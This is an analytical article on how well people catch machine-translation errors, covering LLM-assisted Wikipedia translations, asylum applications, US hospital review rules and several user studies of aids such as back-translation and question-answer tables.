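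If a language model invents a paragraph, a bilingual who compares the two articles should notice that it isn't in the original. Asking a translator to compare the texts again won't help if she added the paragraph herself, because she already knows it isn't there. In either case, someone has to open the cited book to find out whether the citation is genuine, and knowing French only helps them read it.

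OKA's instructions suggested that translators find new sources for unsourced passages, expand existing articles and combine material from several languages. Zimmermann says that OKA now tells translators to leave out any sentence unless they have personally checked that its sources support it, and not to add expansions. OKA is also trying out a second language model to compare each translation with the original, alongside human review.

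Wikipedia's LLM-assisted translation guideline has similar requirements for anyone who uses a large language model (LLM) to translate an article into English. The translator must know both languages well enough to confirm that the translation is accurate, remove invented content, and check that the text fairly reflects the sources in the original article. Editors can keep an unreviewed translation in a personal or draft area if they label it. The guideline sets no language test, so in practice translators judge their own ability, at least until another editor objects.

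### The share of faulty translations on Wikipedia

Zimmermann responds to the criticism by saying that editors have flagged well under 1% of the 10,000 articles for problems of this kind, and that most of the flagged articles had problems only in a small part of the text. He argues that systematic faults would have led to mass deletions or waves of suspensions.

The figure is a useful correction to the impression that a few bad examples can give. But editors can flag an article only if they examine it, so the share they flag depends on two things:

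share flagged = share with faults × share of faulty articles that someone detects

If 5% of the articles contained a serious fault and editors detected one in ten of these, they would have flagged 0.5%, or 50 articles, which fits Zimmermann's description. If they instead detected nearly all the faulty articles, the true rate would be close to the flagged one, and OKA's record would be quite good.

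Many volunteers look over new Wikipedia articles, and they would probably notice broken formatting or nonsensical English. A false citation in fluent prose is much harder to spot, because someone has to suspect it, find the book and, in many cases, read it in a foreign language. The absence of mass deletions is therefore better evidence against obvious faults than against hidden ones.

To avoid cherry-picking, Lebleu checked the first few translations on a list, and soon found errors. That suggests that more than 1% of the translations have errors, but a few articles are too small a sample to estimate the rate, and 404 Media does not report how many Lebleu checked. A random sample would be much more informative. If bilingual editors checked 200 randomly chosen articles in full, they would expect to find about ten with serious faults if the rate were 5%, but only one if it were 0.5%.

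### Asylum applications

Outsiders can trace what went wrong in a Wikipedia article through its public edit history, but asylum files are mostly confidential, and the available evidence comes largely from people who help applicants. The most detailed account is in a Thomson Reuters Foundation report, carried by TRT World and written in the months after ChatGPT's release.

A Brazilian man who speaks Portuguese and cannot read or write spent six months in immigration detention in the United States. He completed his asylum application by speaking into a tablet connected to a translation app. Samara Zuza, a translator who later worked with him, said the form contained the wrong city and state and had sentences reversed, and that the court received this version. She believes his first attempts to be released were rejected because of these errors.

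Both Carlos and Zuza describe the application as badly garbled. Zuza's explanation for the rejections is harder to assess, because a court could have had other reasons and the report does not include the decisions. Some of the errors may have arisen when the software converted Carlos's speech to text, before translating it. Carlos could not have checked the form himself. A person who knew both languages could have corrected the name of his city in a few seconds, but Zuza saw the form only after it had gone to court.

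In the same report, Ariel Koren, founder of Respond Crisis Translation, a group that translates asylum applications, said one of its translators had estimated that MT caused problems in 40% of the Afghan cases he had worked on. This was one person's estimate about his own cases, which presumably included a disproportionate number of applicants whose papers were already in trouble. Koren's group also provides human translation as an alternative to the software, although she knows the software well because she once worked for Google Translate.

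Koren described another case in which lawyers missed a crucial detail in a woman's account of domestic abuse because their translation app kept breaking down and they ran out of time. A perfectly accurate app could cause the same harm if it broke down during an interview, so the case is better evidence about depending on an app than about failing to notice its mistakes.

Nobody seems to know how common any of this is. Aliya Bhatia, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, said the extent of MT use in American immigration work was unclear. The software could have worked well in thousands of applications that nobody had reason to mention, and courts could have refused people because of wrong dates that no one traced to the translation. Collecting more stories like Carlos's would not show which group is larger.

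Officials use MT too. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2019 that immigration officials were told to use Google Translate when examining refugees' social media posts. An applicant who knows that the translation of her own statement might be wrong can at least ask someone to check it, but she is unlikely to see an official's translation of her posts.

### Hospitals and the meaning of "qualified"

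Hospital patients, too, may be unable to tell that staff are working from a bad translation. One UK survey respondent used machine translation to explain medication to a Polish patient. This response shows that staff sometimes rely on unchecked output, but it doesn't show whether the patient took the right tablets.

Some hospitals and clinics use a safer but more limited tool that offers a fixed set of phrases people have translated in advance. Robertson and Díaz cite studies in which both patients and healthcare staff preferred such tools to open-ended MT because they were more reliable. A nurse can check the Polish translation of "Are you allergic to any medicines?" once and use it for years, but the tool can't translate a patient's reply if it isn't on the list.

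American regulators instead rely on human review. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in healthcare. The rule requires hospitals, clinics and insurers that receive federal health funding to have a qualified human translator review MT output when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the original contains complex, technical or non-literal language. A discharge leaflet with doses would clearly need review, but a notice about parking probably would not.

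The rule requires a qualified translator to be more than bilingual. Translators must have demonstrated that they can write and understand both languages, and they must be able to translate accurately and impartially, using any specialised vocabulary the text requires. They may not add, omit or change anything, and they must preserve the tone of the original and follow the profession's ethical principles, including confidentiality.

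These conditions would exclude many of the people hospitals find it convenient to ask. A receptionist who grew up speaking Polish at home may chat easily with patients but not know the Polish for "blood thinner", or may never have written anything longer than a text message in Polish. The rule has a separate category for bilingual staff who speak to patients directly, but qualifying for that category does not qualify someone to review written translations. A patient's daughter might know both languages very well but could be tempted to soften bad news.

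The 2024 text is stricter than Wikipedia's guideline because it requires reviewers to have demonstrated their proficiency. But neither requires them to show that they can find errors in MT, which is a somewhat different skill from translating. A qualified translator with 40 leaflets to approve in a morning could still read the fluent Polish, notice nothing odd, and not check it against the English.

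## Tests of tools and training that help people check

People might miss fewer errors if software showed them which sentences to check, or if they had practised finding the mistakes that machine translation makes. Researchers have tested both ideas, but most of the software tests recruited people who could not read the translation. What helps them may be of little use to someone who can read it.

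### Four aids for people who cannot read the translation

In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) recruited 73 English speakers in the United States who knew little or no Spanish, and analysed the answers of 72. Participants imagined passing on official COVID-19 guidance to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. They saw 20 English texts with Spanish translations, and decided whether each translation was safe to share or needed a bilingual person to review it first. After each decision, they saw the same text and translation again with an aid, and could change their answer. Each participant used one type of aid throughout, and 18 people tested each type.

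To see how the aids work, suppose the English says "People with mild symptoms should stay at home" and the Spanish translation says "severe" instead of "mild".

| Aid | How the software produces it | What the user might see |
|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | A program trained to score translations marks suspect words and colours them by severity | The Spanish word *graves*, marked as a critical error |
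| Language-model explanation | A language model assesses the translation in a few sentences | The translation says "severe" instead of "mild", which changes the advice |
| Back-translation | Google Translate puts the Spanish back into English | People with severe symptoms should stay at home |
| Question-answer table | A language model writes questions about the English, then answers them from the English and from the back-translation | Who should stay at home? People with mild symptoms / People with severe symptoms |

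Highlights and explanations show the user an assessment of the translation. With back-translations and question-answer tables, she has to compare two English texts or two sets of answers herself, although the tables use colour to show which answers differ. The tables depend on back-translation, so they can repeat its mistakes. Their questions also come from the original text, so the tables would probably not reveal a sentence that the software added.

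The table shows how often participants were right and how often they changed a right decision to a wrong one after seeing the aid. The last two columns give shares of all decisions.

| Aid | Right without aid | Right with aid | Changed from right to wrong | Changed to sharing a bad translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 10.0% | 4.4% |
| Explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 13.3% | 4.7% |
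| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| Question-answer table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 7.8% | 3.3% |

All the aids except highlights improved accuracy significantly. Ki and colleagues consider the question-answer table the most effective overall, but the people who used it were more accurate even before they saw it. Back-translation, which anyone can do with a free app, helped about as much. It raised accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, compared with 10.6 for the table, and the two groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly.

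Some of the improvement may have come from having a second look. No group judged the translations twice without an aid, so the experiment cannot show how much a second look alone would have helped.

Ki and colleagues call a change from a right decision to a wrong one "over-reliance", meaning that the participant relied too much on the aid, not on the translation. Of the 48 such changes among people who saw explanations, 31 were decisions to send a good translation for review, which wastes a reviewer's time but does not mislead the neighbour. Changes towards sharing a bad translation were about equally common with highlights, explanations and back-translation, and slightly less common with question-answer tables.

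Without an aid, participants correctly judged 73% of the good translations but only 51% of the bad ones. These figures convert directly into catch rates, false rejection rates and detection scores if a request for review counts as a rejection.

| | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid (all participants) | 50.9% | 26.7% | 0.24 |
| Error highlights | 54.6% | 24.7% | 0.30 |
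| Explanation | 68.1% | 29.1% | 0.39 |
| Back-translation | 62.2% | 19.5% | 0.43 |
| Question-answer table | 68.7% | 15.2% | 0.54 |

People who saw explanations caught bad translations at a similar rate to people who saw question-answer tables, but they rejected about twice as many good translations. Those who saw question-answer tables would still have shared 31% of the bad translations.

Even without help, people who knew very little Spanish scored above zero, probably because Spanish and English share many words and anyone can compare numbers and names. English speakers would probably do worse with Chinese.

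### What the reference answers show about bilinguals

Five people fluent in English and Spanish judged 40 candidate translations to supply the reference answers. They agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.449 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Ki and colleagues then chose the 20 translations on which the five agreed most.

All five bilingual annotators agreed on the ten good translations, but agreement averaged 80% on the ten bad ones. Typically, one annotator would have shared a bad translation that the other four wanted someone to review. Most of the bad translations contained a planted error that changed the meaning, such as an alteration or an omission.

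If the majority of bilinguals was right about which translations were bad, the bilinguals caught about 80% of them, compared with 69% for people who knew little Spanish but had a question-answer table. This comparison favors the bilinguals, because their own votes set the right answers and Ki and colleagues dropped the translations that divided them most. The bilinguals may also have disagreed partly about how serious an error must be before a translation needs review. Still, even people who could read both texts did not always object to a bad translation.

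### A reviewer's workload when errors are rare

Half of the translations in the experiment were bad, far more than most users would encounter. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, cite an evaluation of Google Translate on hospital discharge instructions in which 2% of Spanish sentences contained an error that could cause significant harm.

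Suppose 20 of 1,000 sentences are harmful and people catch and reject sentences at the same rates as in Ki and colleagues' experiment.

| | No aid | Question-answer table |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sentences sent for review | 10 | 14 |
| Good sentences sent for review | 262 | 149 |
| Harmful sentences shared | 10 | 6 |

The aid improves both results, but the bilingual reviewer still has to read 163 sentences, only 14 of which are harmful. With so few errors to find, she could easily become complacent. So even with an aid for people who can't read the translation, a bilingual still needs to check it carefully.

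### Earlier trials of back-translation

Back-translation is popular because it needs no knowledge of the other language, but it can mislead. It can hide an error, as when software translates "J'ai trente ans" as "I have thirty years" and then translates that back into perfect French. It can also make a good translation look wrong. An English speaker who writes "story" may get the correct Spanish word *historia*, see it come back as "history", and needlessly change the sentence.

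In an earlier experiment, back-translation made people more confident without improving their translations (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021, *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*). Fifty-two English speakers wrote messages for online forms, such as a special request to a hotel, and submitted them in Czech or Estonian. They could reword their English as often as they liked while the software updated the translation. For some messages, they also saw a back-translation, highlights on English words that seemed to cause errors, or suggestions for rewording. Native speakers later rated the translations.

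Back-translation raised participants' confidence by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale but had no significant effect on the quality of the final text. Overall, confidence correlated only weakly with quality (0.14).

The revisions help explain why quality hardly changed. When participants reworded a message with only a back-translation to guide them, the Czech or Estonian translation matched their English better, by 0.33 points out of 5. But the reworded English was also 0.24 points less faithful to the message they were supposed to send. One participant corrected a mistranslation of "English" as "Englishman" by writing "English language" instead. Another changed "has expired" to "out of date", and the Czech then described an identity card as obsolete.

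Mehandru and colleagues tested back-translation on a decision with higher stakes. Sixty-five physicians who knew no Chinese were shown 28 sentences from emergency-department discharge instructions, with Google's Chinese translations. The physicians decided whether they would give each translation to a patient, first without help and then with an aid. The aid was a back-translation for 35 physicians and a quality label for the other 30. A program chose the label from three descriptions, ranging from "consistent with the source" to missing significant parts of the meaning.

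Physicians who saw quality labels made better decisions overall on a measure that takes confidence into account, but those who saw back-translations were better at detecting the errors with the highest clinical risk. A likely reason is that the labels gave little warning about seven of the nine translations that three bilingual physicians had judged to pose at least a moderate risk. The program labelled two of the seven as consistent with the source and the other five as retaining most of its meaning. A back-translation at least lets a physician notice that a drug or an instruction looks wrong.

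### Why the findings differ

Zouhar and colleagues measured the quality of a text, while Mehandru and colleagues and Ki and colleagues asked people to decide whether to use one. Ki and colleagues say that Zouhar's experiment showed no improvement in decision accuracy, but its participants never had to accept or reject a translation. Noticing that a Czech sentence is wrong is easier than finding English wording that the software will translate correctly.

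The Czech and Estonian experiment also had less room for improvement, with final translations averaging 4.19 out of 5 for overall quality. Mehandru and colleagues chose error-prone sentences, and Ki and colleagues made sure half of theirs were bad.

Back-translation could work less well in daily use than in Ki and colleagues' experiment. They mostly used planted errors, so Google Translate had no particular tendency to undo them when it translated the Spanish back. An ordinary user runs a system's own mistakes back through the same system. If it wrongly treats two words as equivalent in one direction, it may do the same in the other and return the original sentence, hiding the error.

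Measures that combine accuracy with confidence make the results harder to compare. A right decision counts in a person's favour and a wrong one counts against her, and both count more if she is confident. Let *a* be the share of right decisions and *c* her confidence from 1 to 5. If she is equally confident about right and wrong decisions, then

confidence-weighted accuracy = (2*a* − 1) × *c* ÷ 5

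Someone who is right 60% of the time scores 0.12 with a confidence of 3 and 0.16 with a confidence of 4, even though her decisions are no better. Mehandru and colleagues report an overall advantage for quality labels on this type of measure, so greater confidence could account for part of it. Ki and colleagues also report plain accuracy, which gives firmer evidence that people decided better.

People's opinions of an aid are a poor substitute for either measure. In the experiment by Ki and colleagues, participants gave explanations the same helpfulness rating as back-translations and question-answer tables (4.39 out of 5), although explanations improved accuracy only about half as much.

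### Practice at finding errors

Researchers can also teach people what to look for, rather than give them an aid for each translation. Such training seems uncommon. Carpuat and colleagues describe a survey of 2,520 public service professionals in the UK, a third of whom had used MT at work, mostly without formal training. Carpuat and colleagues argue for more "machine translation literacy", which includes knowing how MT works, when it is useful and what using it may lead to.

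Zhang and Torres-Hostench (2022), in *Training in machine translation post-editing for foreign language students*, tested a ten-hour course. The participants were 16 native Chinese speakers with upper-intermediate Spanish who were taking a master's course in translation in Spain. Eight volunteered for the training, and the other eight were the control group.

The course covered six types of error: wrong meaning, word order, official names, prepositions, omissions and style that was too formal or informal. Students practised spotting, classifying and then correcting errors. They had four hours of classes and six hours of exercises at home.

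Both groups took the same test before the course and about a month later. It contained ten Chinese sentences with Spanish translations from Google Translate, nine of which had one error each. Students could use the internet. They received 0 points for missing an error, 1 for marking it without changing it, 2 for an unsuccessful correction and 3 for a successful one. The table gives average scores. Omissions and official names each appeared in two sentences, and the table combines the scores for each pair.

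| Type of error | Control, before | Control, after | Trained, before | Trained, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 2.2 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Official name | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Preposition | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| Word order | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Style | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Wrong meaning, first sentence | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Wrong meaning, second sentence | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

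All eight trained students corrected every omission and official name in the second test. They also improved greatly on prepositions and word order. Meaning and style remained more difficult. Almost none of them corrected the second sentence with a wrong meaning, but Zhang and Torres-Hostench later judged it an unsuitable example, so the result for this type of error depends on a single sentence.

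The pattern makes sense, because students can check every official name and preposition one by one, while a wrong meaning could be anywhere and they have to understand both the source sentence and its translation to find it. The course did help with some adequacy errors, though, since omissions and wrong names also change the meaning of a text. A useful follow-up study would test whether students can learn an equally simple routine for checking numbers, dates and negatives.

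Zhang and Torres-Hostench acknowledge that the volunteers may have been more motivated than the control group. The volunteers also did worse on the first test, so they might have improved somewhat without the course, though probably not enough to finish so far ahead. The second test came only a few days after the course, covered exactly the types of error that students had practised, and reused the same sentences. It does not show how well they would find unfamiliar errors in a long document six months later.

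The scores also combine finding an error with correcting it. Screen recordings from the first test showed students looking up prepositions and grammar online but leaving the sentence unchanged because they doubted their Spanish. Some of them may have suspected an error and received no points. Training might have made such students more willing to correct errors, as well as better at noticing them.

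This willingness is a drawback if people also change things that were right. After the course, trained students made an average of 14 edits, of which seven were successful corrections. The control group made 16, of which about five were successful. The trained students were more accurate and faster, taking about 24 minutes compared with 26. But half of their edits did not correct any of the test's errors, which suggests that training should include many sentences without errors.

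Training could also let people experience the effects of errors. Xiao and colleagues suggest that their museum task could inspire training tools, since people were told when they had made a wrong choice. A course might combine such feedback with practice on particular types of error.

### Aids for people who understand both languages

*Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) tested aids on 45 people whose French ranged from basic to fluent. Participants listened to French recordings and read an English machine translation of each sentence. They could give up points to replace any sentence with a professional translation. A language model then answered a question using only the English text, so participants did best by replacing only sentences whose errors would lead to a wrong answer.

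Some participants also saw the translation software's transcript of the French, and others saw the English with suspected errors highlighted. The table shows the average final scores.

| Knowledge of French | No aid | Transcript | Error highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 39.6 | 34.0 | 41.8 |
| Intermediate | 30.0 | 56.7 | 34.1 |
| Fluent | 71.0 | 54.2 | 43.0 |

Transcripts helped intermediate speakers a lot, perhaps because they could read French words they had not caught by ear. Fluent speakers did worse with either aid. Han and colleagues suggest a transcript may have led them to listen less carefully. Fluent speakers gave the same share of correct answers, 70%, with or without a transcript, so their lower score must have come mainly from paying for replacements they did not need.

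Each figure in the table comes from only four to seven people, so the drop among fluent speakers could easily be due to chance. Han and colleagues grouped participants by their own ratings of their French, then moved some up or down according to how closely their judgments of translation quality matched an automatic score. People who were good at judging translations were therefore more likely to count as fluent, which weakens the evidence that knowing French was why fluent speakers did best overall.

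Highlights led to the highest share of correct answers across all participants (70%, compared with 65% without an aid) but also to the lowest average score. People tended to replace any highlighted sentence, whether or not the error affected the answer. The highlighting program had access to a correct English version of each recording. An ordinary app would not, so its highlights would probably be less accurate.

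### Which results carry over to bilinguals

Highlights did little to help the English speakers in the experiment by Ki and colleagues, but that result does not carry over to bilinguals, because the participants could not read the Spanish words that the program marked. One complained that highlights would help only people who already knew Spanish. A bilingual can compare a marked word with the source and decide whether the program is right, but she may check only the marked words. When the program found nothing, participants saw a message that the AI had not detected any errors, and a busy bilingual might stop reading after seeing it.

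The gains from back-translation also do not carry over directly to bilingual users. English speakers with no Spanish used it to learn what the translation meant, which a bilingual user can usually do by reading the translation. For a bilingual user, a back-translation is a third text to read and another possible source of mistakes. It might still help someone who is weaker in one language, such as a heritage speaker who reads English much faster than Turkish.

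A back-translation reveals an error only to someone who can recognise the difference. Suppose a Turkish speaker writes *affetmiş* to report that someone has apparently forgiven her ex-husband. The English translation drops "apparently", so the back-translation has *affetti*, and the changed ending shows what was lost. But many of Tosun's early bilinguals might accept the two Turkish sentences as the same. A question such as "Did the speaker see it happen?" would probably help them more.

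A table of questions might help bilinguals with a good command of both languages mainly by prompting them to look at the source again. If so, a reminder to do that could work nearly as well. Displaying the source may not be enough, since Chung's learners did no better when it stayed on the screen. Another simple option is to show translations from two different systems. Carpuat and colleagues cite research in which people benefited from seeing more than one version. Disagreements between the two would show a bilingual where to look, although both systems could make the same mistake.

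Researchers could test whether bilinguals need information or only prompting by asking them to send a long series of translated messages, with an error in perhaps one in 20. One group would have no aid, one would have to confirm that they had compared each message with the source, and one would answer a specific question about each message, such as which date the source gives. A fourth group would see highlights, and a fifth would see a question-answer table. If the group that only had to confirm caught as many errors as the group with the table, the software's information would have added little. If people clicked "confirm" and sent the errors anyway, the specific question would be a better test of prompting, because they could not answer it without looking at the source.
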